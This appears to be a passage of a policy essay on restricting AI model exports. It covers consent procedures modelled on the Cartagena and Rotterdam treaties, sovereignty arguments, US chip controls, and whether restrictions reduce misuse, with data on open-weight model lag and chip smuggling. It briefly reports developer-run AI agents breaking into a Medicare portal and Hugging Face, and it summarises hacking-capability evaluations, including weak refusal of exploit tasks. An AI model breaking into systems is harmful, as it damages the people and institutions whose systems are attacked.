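The full procedure applies only before the first shipment of an organism that someone intends to release into the environment. Organisms passing through a country are exempt, as are those going to a secure laboratory that meets the importer's standards. Grain that people will eat or process, but not plant, follows a lighter procedure. A government that approves such grain for domestic use must tell the other parties within 15 days through an online exchange called the Biosafety Clearing-House. Importing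 countries can still restrict the grain under their own laws.

### A consent procedure for a frontier model

No treaty requires consent of this kind for AI. Such a requirement would work best when a developer delivers weights under contract to a data centre abroad, because that transfer has a sender, a recipient and a date. The right-hand column below shows one possible design.

| Question | Cartagena Protocol | Delivery of model weights |
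|---|---|---|
| What requires a notice? | The first shipment of an organism for release into the environment | The first delivery of a model above an agreed level of danger, and later versions with much greater abilities |
| What does the notice contain? | The modification, intended use, risk assessment, handling and legal status at home | Results of hacking and biology tests, whether the safeguards survive further training, the data centre's security, intended use and legal status at home |
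| Who receives it? | A designated national authority | A designated national authority, with help from an AI safety institute |
| When is the answer due? | Acknowledgement in 90 days, decision in 270 | Acknowledgement in 10 days, decision in 60 |
| What if nobody answers? | No consent | No delivery |

The deadlines are shorter because AI develops quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had a successor by September, so a government that took 270 days would often be deciding about an outdated model. But 60 days is very little time for a ministry that has never tested an AI model. A receiving state could extend the deadline once, and the developer could offer monitored remote access in the meantime.

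If a government doesn't object to remote access within 60 days, the developer could be allowed to offer the service, because it can end access at any time. Delivering weights is much harder to reverse, so it should require explicit approval. Treating all silence as refusal would leave people without useful services because an official was busy or a ministry had no staff.

Developers would worry about revealing their methods. The protocol lets an exporter mark information as confidential, except for a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment and emergency plans. A similar rule would suit AI. A government could publish the finding that a model can break into hospital networks but keep the instructions for doing so secret.

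Article 17 of the protocol, on accidental releases, may be even more useful. A government that learns of a release likely to cause significant harm abroad must immediately notify the affected states, and every party must register a contact point for such warnings. A known contact point might have kept OpenAI's Medicare warning from sitting unread in an inbox for public tips. Such a register would be cheap, and governments could set one up without agreeing on anything else about AI.

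### Where consent breaks down

When a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no importer to name in the notice and no single government to ask for consent. Requiring every state's consent would let any one of them veto publication for all the others, while requiring only the home state's consent would give the receiving states no say. A weaker alternative could follow the protocol's rule for grain, under which the home state tells all other states what it has approved without asking for their consent. For weights, the notice would have to come before publication to be of much use, because a country can stop a grain shipment more easily than a download.

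Refusing remote access works better, but only against some harms. The developer can block accounts and connections from the country that refused. Some residents will get around the block, but local hospitals and banks probably won't, so the refusal protects people from depending on a bad product, though not from a gang that uses the model in a neighbouring country. The country that refused would still face the gang's attacks, and would have to defend itself without the model.

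Countries that cannot test models depend on what the exporter tells them. The protocol helps by letting them charge the exporter for the risk assessment, but somebody still has to notice if the assessment is poor. Tran expects unequal national capacities to make cross-border AI harms more frequent and more severe. Several small states could share a testing institute, or rely on one in a country they trust, though states that rely on the same institute will all repeat its mistakes. The protocol's notice includes the results of any earlier notifications to other states, which would let a government with no experts of its own see whether better-equipped ones had objected.

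Third states have almost no say. Under the protocol, the risk assessment concerns the place where the organism is likely to end up, and the importing country's safety measures cover harm within its own territory. The Basel Convention extends consultation to more countries, but only to those the waste passes through. A hacking model delivered to a company in Kenya could be used against a bank in Chile, and Chile would have no say under either approach. Only the home state's duty under the no-harm rule might protect Chile.

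### Selling abroad what is banned at home

Under the Rotterdam Convention, a state that has banned a chemical at home as too dangerous may still export it, but must notify the importing country before the first shipment after the ban and before the first shipment in each later year. France went further. A 2018 law prohibited the production, storage and transport in France of pesticides containing substances that the EU had refused to approve for health or environmental reasons. The prohibition applied from 2022, and its scope meant that it also stopped exports.

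An association of pesticide makers argued that France's ban violated their freedom of enterprise and would protect nobody, because foreign customers would buy from competitors. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws against the constitution, upheld the ban in *Decision no. 2019-823 QPC of 31 January 2020* (2020). It held that parliament may consider the effects that activities in France have on the environment abroad, even in countries where the pesticides are legal. It also noted that companies had just over three years to adapt.

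The Council deferred to parliament's judgement and asked only whether the balance with free enterprise was "manifestly unbalanced". It did not show that foreign farmers would use less of the pesticides. The decision therefore establishes that harm abroad can be a legitimate reason for a restriction in France, but it is not evidence that such a restriction works. The Council also relied on an EU procedure that had already established the harm, so a government that restricts an AI model because of a disputed danger would have a weaker case. To use the French argument, it would also need to ban the model at home, which the US government did not do in June 2026.

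The AI Act is more permissive about exports. Article 5 prohibits placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them for certain practices. These include some forms of social scoring, in which people are treated unfairly because of a score based on their behaviour. But the Act defines "placing on the market" and "putting into service" as supplying a system in the Union, so it does not prohibit an EU company from building a social scoring system and selling it only to a government outside the EU. The company might still break the law if it ran the system itself on that government's behalf, because the Act also applies to users established in the EU.

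Another EU law, the 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, closes part of the gap. Exporters may need a licence for unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities tell them the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. But this rule covers only technology specially designed for covert surveillance, which would leave out many of the systems that Article 5 prohibits.

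Human rights groups have objected to this since before the Act became law. In December 2023, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard" and said that China had used surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in programmes targeting Uyghurs. AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, calls the gap a dangerous loophole. More than 100 organisations have asked the EU to stop exporting products it bans at home. PowerShift's *Toxic Double Standards* describes their campaign as covering pesticides, toys and intrusive AI.

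Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but left the gap in place. They banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Companies had until 2 December to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society groups jointly complained that European companies could still export systems they may not sell in the EU, "profiting from human rights violations abroad".

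The EU adopted the Act mainly under its power to regulate its internal market, and the Act's stated purpose is to protect people from harmful AI in the Union. Export rules normally rest on the EU's separate power over trade. This legal division explains why the Act contains no export ban, but not why the EU has no equivalent rule elsewhere. Defenders of such exports can also repeat the pesticide makers' argument about foreign competitors, or say that it is paternalistic to overrule a government that wants the product.

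Prior informed consent works badly for many of these systems because the buyer is often the receiving government. If a police force orders a system to track a minority, its government already knows what the system does and has agreed to the import. The people at risk are its own citizens, and no treaty procedure requires their consent. A Rotterdam-style notice would help if the receiving state might not know a product's dangers, but for a tool of repression, only the home state's refusal to allow the export would make a difference.

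## Do export restrictions respect or override the sovereignty of other countries?

A receiving state can refuse a foreign AI system, but it normally cannot make the home state supply one. Governments that lose access tend to complain that the supplier has ignored their sovereignty, while the supplier's government says it is exercising its own. Both can be right because "sovereignty" has several meanings.

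### Three meanings of sovereignty

The oldest meaning of sovereignty is control of one's own territory. A sovereign state makes and enforces the law there, and other states may not do so without its permission. An ordinary refusal to export leaves this control intact. When the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, no American official exercised authority in France or Kenya, and both countries could still regulate whatever AI they had.

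Sovereignty also means equality among states. Under the UN Charter, all members have the same legal standing, whatever their size. The home state therefore has no general authority to decide what is good for other countries, though equality doesn't require it to treat all its customers alike.

In debates about technology, sovereignty increasingly means not depending on other countries. Omaar's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* criticises AI sovereignty, which it describes as a nation's effort to build its own capabilities rather than rely on foreign ones. It also quotes the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, who told Asia-Pacific governments that American export packages would give them "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization". A country that buys such a package may control its data but still depends on American suppliers.

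Few states are sovereign in this last sense. According to The National Law Review, about nine-tenths of the world's computing power for developing frontier models is under American or Chinese control. The Emirati model K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION, both products of national AI efforts, build on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Lula defende soberania digital* (Abrão, 2026) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, declared in August 2026 that his country was ready for the AI era but ruled out competing with China or the United States.

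### How governments reacted to the June order

G7 leaders met at Évian in France a few days after the order. At lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron warned about a supplier that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He said this would hurt the American companies as well as the economies building on their products.

Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast. He did not object to restrictions as such, but he wanted security agencies to cooperate across borders, and promised more money for French AI in case they didn't.

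India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health had received access to Mythos 5 before the order, across more than 15 countries including India, Japan, France and Australia.

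The European Commission accepted that powerful models might justify protective measures, but said these should not discriminate against trusted partners. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier added that Europe "must be able to act on its own terms" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed that technological sovereignty "was never abstract".

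Several delegations talked to Howard Lutnick, the American Commerce Secretary, about a "trusted partner" status that could have covered both countries and companies. The summit ended without an agreement.

These leaders wanted access for allies or democracies, which is much narrower than access for every sovereign state. Macron said democracies wanted to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. Kenya attended parts of the summit as a guest, but it is unclear whether a list of trusted partners would have included it. African governments had already begun to look for alternatives. In April 2025, around 50 of them endorsed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

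### The freedom to withhold

The simplest defence of an export restriction is that a state may keep what its own people have made. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that nations have a moral duty to trade for their mutual benefit, but that each may judge whether a particular trade would harm it. Other nations gain an enforceable right to trade only by treaty. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of the American embargo against Nicaragua in 1986.

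Antonelli (2026) objects in *Entre Washington e Pequim* that the American chip rule of November 2026 limits Brazil's technological sovereignty, but accepts that no country has to give strategic technology to its adversaries.

Vattel's argument establishes that a state may decide whether to export, but not that its decision is a good one. A government that withholds a tool for protecting hospitals because it dislikes the receiving state's president may be acting within its rights, but it neglects the moral duty to trade that Vattel recognised. The argument also covers only withholding, so it doesn't give any state a right to release something that endangers others.

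### The duty to protect others

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in "Eroding Sovereignty" (1997) that states may not pursue their own economic goals by means that seriously harm people outside their borders. He was mainly concerned with environmental damage, but the reasoning also applies to AI. If a government lets a company publish weights that make it much easier to build a pandemic virus, it exposes people in every country to a risk they never accepted. Druzin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from international law, although they argue for regulating developers in general rather than for restricting exports.

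On this view, a restriction respects other countries' sovereignty. If states are equals, none may put another's population at risk, and the people in danger have a claim to protection.

The home state usually decides for itself how grave the risk is, so it can use Shue's argument as a pretext. One check is whether it also restricts the technology at home. The June order targeted only foreigners, and the government justified it on grounds of American national security. Shue's argument could support some restriction on a model like Fable 5, but not the one Lutnick chose.

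### The objection to paternalism

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg modelled a person's autonomy on the sovereignty of a state. Competent adults may take risks that fall mainly on themselves, much as a state governs its own territory. By the same comparison, a state may accept risks that fall mainly on its own people. Suppose Kenya's health ministry has seen test results showing that an American diagnostic model sometimes misses tumours, but wants the model anyway because many patients would otherwise never have their scans read. If the US government blocks the export for the patients' own good, it substitutes its judgement for that of a government that knows Kenyan hospitals better.

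Opponents of paternalism can still accept delaying an export. John Stuart Mill thought it right to stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because he presumably did not want to fall into the river. A home state may likewise hold a shipment until the receiving state understands the hazard, which is the purpose of prior informed consent.

The comparison between states and persons has a serious weakness, because someone who takes up a dangerous sport risks their own life, whereas a health minister accepts risks on behalf of patients. The objection to paternalism is therefore stronger when the receiving government is accountable to the people at risk, and weakest when it wants to use the system to repress them.

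A paternalistic refusal may also be legal. Kenya has no enforceable right to the model unless a treaty gives it one, so its complaint is that the United States refused for a disrespectful reason.

### The claim to notice and continuity

Macron's warning about the switch resembles the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Pettit extended this view to states in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). On this view, Europe's problem began before the June order and continued after Lutnick withdrew it, because Washington could cut off access whenever it liked. Published criteria, a duty to give reasons and a chance to appeal would make the power less arbitrary.

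The American government also encouraged other countries to depend on its companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to ensure that allies "are building on American technology". A month later, *From consumers to code* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, warned foreign leaders that Washington was trying to turn its advantage in AI into the next global dependency. A government that invites other countries to depend on its technology owes them more consideration than one that only allows its sale.

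International law offers a partial precedent. In 1980 the World Health Organization was considering moving a regional office out of Egypt after three decades there. The International Court of Justice advised that the two sides had to consult in good faith, and that whichever side wanted to end the arrangement had to give the other reasonable notice. But the WHO and Egypt had an agreement with each other, while most foreign users of American AI have only a contract with a company.

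The June order is a better example of vulnerability than of broken reliance. Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026), and most customers could go back to the one they had used the week before. An order against all of one developer's models would be far more disruptive, especially for a hospital or tax office that had built its software around them.

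Advance notice can also defeat the purpose of a restriction. If attackers are already using a model, 30 days' warning gives them another 30 days to use it. A reasonable version of the claim would require notice only for planned restrictions. In an emergency, the home state would immediately explain the restriction to the affected governments and try to keep hospitals and network defenders connected, if necessary to an older model.

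If a country downloads a model's open weights, no foreign government can switch the model off, but nobody can withdraw the weights from criminals either.

### What the UN General Assembly has said about access

The broadest claim to foreign technology is in the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States. Article 13 gives every state a right to benefit from advances in science and technology for its development. The General Assembly adopted the Charter in 1974 by 120 votes to 6, with the United States voting against. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and a text that the main technology exporters opposed is poor evidence of customary law.

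The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote and both limited to non-military AI. In March it approved an American draft that called on members to help developing countries gain equitable access to the benefits of safe AI. In July it approved a Chinese draft on building AI capacity, which called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".

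Modi or Macron could cite these texts as a political commitment, and the American draft is awkward for a government that later excluded foreigners by nationality. But a state can withhold a particular model without breaking a general promise of access to AI's benefits. The American draft also repeatedly refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so a home state could reply that the model it is withholding doesn't meet that description.

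### Consent in three cases

The four arguments lead to different conclusions depending on who is in danger. Suppose Kenya wants three American models. The first is the diagnostic model, which is dangerous only to Kenyan patients. The second finds flaws in banking software. A Kenyan bank wants the model's weights to protect itself, but thieves could steal them and attack banks in Chile. The third is a biology model whose weights could help someone start a pandemic.

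| Argument | Diagnostic model | Hacking model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withhold | Washington may refuse | Washington may refuse | Washington may refuse |
| Duty to protect others | No reason to refuse if Kenya agrees | Washington must take reasonable care, perhaps by keeping the weights | Washington must keep the weights from spreading if it can |
| Objection to paternalism | Washington should respect Kenya's informed choice | Does not apply to a refusal that protects Chile | Does not apply to a refusal that protects the world |
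| Claim to continuity | Notice, and time to find a replacement | Notice, unless an attack is likely | A safer substitute at most |

If Kenya's government knows the risks of the diagnostic model and can fairly speak for the patients, nobody else has grounds to complain once it consents.

Kenya can accept the risk that thieves will use the hacking model against Kenyan banks, but it cannot accept the same risk on Chile's behalf. Similarly, under treaty law, two states cannot impose obligations on a third without its consent. Washington could also ask for Chile's consent, but the thieves might attack a bank in Peru or Poland instead, so it would have to ask nearly every government.

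The biology model endangers everyone, so one government's objection would still stand even if 190 others accepted the model. Refusing the model doesn't protect a country, because a virus released elsewhere can still reach its population.

It would be absurd to require a state to get permission from everyone an export might affect, since even ordinary computers help some criminals. When consent is unavailable, the no-harm rule requires the home state to ask whether the remaining risk is reasonable. The home state should still listen to the receiving state, which may know of benefits that officials in Washington have overlooked, but the receiving state's consent is not enough to justify the export.

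### American rules for companies in other countries

A refusal to export applies only within the home state's borders, but some American rules also cover products that have left the United States or were never there. The November 2026 rule covers servers and components made in other countries with American technology, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026).

The unenforced Diffusion Rule would have gone further by extending American law to the weights of large closed models trained anywhere in the world in data centres built around American chips. A company in Abu Dhabi could have needed the US government's permission to send its own model to a customer in Brazil.

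Rules like these touch on the oldest meaning of sovereignty, because they regulate what people do in another state's territory. In the classic ruling, the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its laws to conduct abroad. Under that ruling, American inspectors may not raid a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's permission. It is harder to say whether the United States may tell the owner what to do with the chips, and many lawyers would require a genuine link between the state and the conduct it regulates.

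In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a state gains no authority over people abroad because they possess something that came from it. Britain ordered several companies to ignore the ban, and a Dutch court refused to apply it. Washington lifted the ban within five months.

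The countries that the United States singled out in November 2026 reacted much more mildly. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Malaysian authorities planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using the country to violate other states' laws, including export controls. They also sought "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

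Brazil set up a task force and considered contesting the rule, but had not decided to. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*, officials acknowledged that American control over the chip supply gives Washington great influence over who can buy chips.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He compared it to a Saudi oil investor wanting the oil sent home for processing. But he would not agree to anything that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The condition he described came from negotiations with Washington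 and differs from the November rule, which concerns who receives and uses advanced chips.

Anwar's comparison suggests the best defence of the American rules, which is that they work like the terms of a contract. Nobody has to buy an Nvidia chip, and a buyer who does accepts the conditions attached to it. This is fair if the buyer knew the conditions in advance, but the defence is much less convincing for a data centre that bought its chips years ago and now needs a licence to rent them to a new customer.

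The buyer's government may also have little real choice. When the Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to license a sale to Brazil, it considers Brazil's own export controls and how far the authorities cooperate with the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, limits on other kinds of chips and a lower place in the American classification of countries, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). This puts pressure on other states over how they govern their own territory, though it is probably not illegal. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not regard American economic measures, including the embargo, as a breach of the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

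The United States also wants help that its partners cannot easily give. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said "We do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company suspected of making false declarations about servers, since February 2025. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, similarly complained that the American server maker Supermicro had provided very little information, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

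The objection based on equality is stronger than the one based on territory. An American-owned data centre in São Paulo can receive advanced chips without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports, while a Brazilian-owned one in the same city has to apply for a licence and wait. ABES, the Brazilian software industry association, said this could create unequal competition. The US government can reply that it has more power over the parent companies of American data centres, so it can punish them if the chips are diverted. That difference is real, but Brazil could meet part of the concern by allowing inspections. Without such an alternative, the exemption encourages Brazilians to rent computing power from American companies, which makes Brazil more dependent on the country that can cut off its access.

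## Do the restrictions reduce the risk?

A government may have the power to restrict AI exports, and good reasons to want to, without making anyone safer. A restriction protects people abroad only to the extent that four conditions hold:

1. The people who would misuse the AI are foreigners whom the restriction covers.
2. They can't get something nearly as good elsewhere.
3. They can't get round the restriction.
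4. The harm it prevents is greater than the harm that follows when foreign defenders lose access too.

A restriction meant to protect the home state should be judged by whether it makes that state safer. A chip control that delays a rival army's use of AI by a year may succeed even if it makes no hospital in a third state safer.

### Who would misuse the model?

Export controls cover foreigners and foreign destinations, so they don't stop an American from using an American model to steal from a bank in Chile. They also don't apply to agents that a developer runs itself, such as those that broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face.

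Foreign criminals and intelligence services are a real worry, but there seems to be no public figure for how much misuse comes from outside the home state. If foreigners carried out 60% of the attacks made with a model, even a perfect export ban would leave the other 40%. Refusing to publish the model's weights keeps them from domestic criminals as well.

### How long before a substitute appears?

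Someone who can't get a restricted model can download an open-weight one. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a given open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases.

The research organisation Epoch AI has an index that combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It later scored a model from the Chinese company Z.ai both overall and on hacking alone (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

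The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at hacking. It tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate from an index of hacking ability.

| Source and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
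|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months (from release dates) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months (from release dates) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
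| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two with non-public questions, put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The longer estimates are therefore probably closer to the truth for general ability. For hacking, the two government institutes, CAISI and AISI, agree that GLM-5.2 is about four months behind, except on long attacks. AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

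All these figures describe how quickly open-weight models caught up with older closed ones. A government that restricts a new model needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match that model, which may be longer. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) makes this point with a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60. In Epoch AI's data, the four-month lag corresponds to 8 index points. This is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

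This matters most for models like Mythos. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its figures for how far open-weight models lag don't predict whether those models will repeat the jumps. The British and American institutes got a partial answer in July, when they jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. AISI had reported the first success, by Mythos Preview, three months earlier.

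Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. The institutes gave it 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. So a restriction on a Mythos-class model might delay attacks on weakly protected networks very little, but delay attacks on well-maintained software considerably more.

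The lag may also depend on the restriction itself. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, may help explain these uneven results. If Chinese developers distill American models, cutting off their access could also slow their development of substitutes. That would be a reason to block bulk collection of answers, which a developer can do without turning away ordinary foreign customers.

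### Smuggled chips and rented computing power

The evidence on evasion is mostly about chips. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, David Peters, the senior American official for export enforcement, was asked whether smuggling was happening and answered "Simply put, yes". A congresswoman said his agency had only 11 officers abroad checking how buyers used American products, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*.

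Courts have established only a small part of the total chip smuggling. A Houston businessman pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. American prosecutors have since alleged larger diversions, including one of about $510 million in a few weeks of 2025, but Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* stresses that those defendants have not been convicted. Trade records also suggest that the court cases don't cover all the smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

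Estimates of the total depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected:

- For 2024 alone, the think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.
- Up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, as Diario TI reports.
- In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* points out that the firm did not disclose the number of chips.

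None of this includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents, a range so wide that it mostly shows how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows. The American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals, but it is too early to judge its effect.

The chip controls have still probably held China back. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total supply, including smuggled and rented chips, at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, compared with about 20 million sold worldwide by the leading chip designers. The controls can therefore serve the American aim of slowing a rival even if China can partly get around them.

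Restricting computing power does much less to protect a hospital in a third state from criminals, who need far less of it than a company training a frontier model. Once someone has published a capable model, criminals can use it without smuggling anything. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Hardly any comparable evidence exists on how many foreigners would get around a ban on using a model remotely. They might borrow an American's account or buy access through a reseller. The June 2026 order could have tested this, but Anthropic shut out Americans too, so nobody learned how well a nationality check would have worked.

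### What foreign defenders lose

Defenders use models like Mythos to find software flaws before attackers do. The number of disclosed flaws jumped after Anthropic introduced Mythos, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) treats the jump as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. The June order took Mythos 5 away from Anthropic's foreign partners, and in July the model was still limited to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review.

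Foreigners benefit from some repairs that Americans make. If an American bank finds a flaw in a widely used browser and the developer fixes it, users in Kenya get the fix too. But nobody in America is likely to examine a Kenyan bank's payment system or an old Australian government portal, so local defenders need their own access to frontier AI to protect those systems.

The size of the loss is unknown. No public data show how many flaws the foreign partners had repaired, or whether any attack succeeded because they lost access to the model. The first cutoff lasted only a few weeks, so the damage may have been small. A longer one could be worse, especially as attackers abroad get access to open-weight models that are almost as good.

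Some foreign access continued. In their joint July test, the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading American models that had their system-level safeguards switched off. A foreign government institute can evidently take part in work with such models when the home state cooperates. But the institute's role is to measure what models can do, so its participation doesn't show that a team repairing a hospital's network would get the same access.

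Defenders can also use open-weight models. AISI notes that an organisation can run such a model without sending data to the developer, and that the developer can't withdraw it. A hospital worried about another American cutoff has a good reason to choose a slightly weaker model it can keep.

### Did customers move to Chinese models?

A restriction can increase the risk if it drives users from a supervised service to a model that nobody supervises. Z.ai can't monitor or cut off someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2, and the model's safeguards are weak. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step.

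Chinese models are popular. According to The National Law Review, in mid-2026 they processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, and Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than a billion times. But OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. Many people use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and a company that has settled on one supplier has little need for a switching service. Downloads don't measure use well either, since one person may download a model many times and another may run one copy for thousands of people.

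These figures also don't show what happened after the June order, because they are totals for one period, without separate figures for before and after the order. Chinese models had been growing in popularity long before then. Downloads of DeepSeek's models, for example, had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Even a jump in the second half of June would be hard to interpret. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and Kimi K3 followed a month later. Both gave customers reasons to switch that were unrelated to the order. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called the summer a breakout period for open models because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the coding work that had made Anthropic rich. Comparing foreign customers with American ones would not isolate the order's effect, because Americans lost Fable 5 as well. The order plausibly pushed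 some foreign companies towards Chinese models, but there is no good evidence of how many.

### How much misuse would a restriction prevent?

Evasion and substitutes both reduce how much misuse an export control prevents. Suppose a model is useful to attackers for 12 months, until newer models make it obsolete. An export control stops half of the foreign misuse, and the rest continues because some attackers evade it. After 4 months, an equally good open-weight model appears, and the control prevents no further misuse. If foreign misuse would otherwise have been spread evenly over the year, the control prevents ½ × 4/12, or about 17%, of it.

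The result depends on the lag and on when the misuse would have happened. Attackers might rush to use a new model before defenders have prepared, or they might need months to learn what it can do. In the table, "early" means that half of the year's misuse would fall in the first 3 months and the rest would be spread evenly over the other 9. "Late" means that half would fall in the last 3 months.

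| Lag before a substitute | Misuse spread evenly | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 17% | 28% | 11% |
| 6 months | 25% | 33% | 17% |
| 8 months | 33% | 39% | 22% |

The control can't prevent more than 50% of the misuse in any of these cases, because it stops only half even while it works. That half is an invented figure, and a government would need to replace it with one based on evidence from its own enforcement. The calculation also overstates the benefit by counting some misuse that is only delayed, since some attackers would wait for the substitute. It could also understate the benefit, because a substitute may match the restricted model on average but still be worse at the most dangerous tasks, as Kimi K3 was at writing exploits.

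The percentages apply only to foreign misuse. If foreigners account for 60% of all misuse, the 17% becomes 10% of the total.

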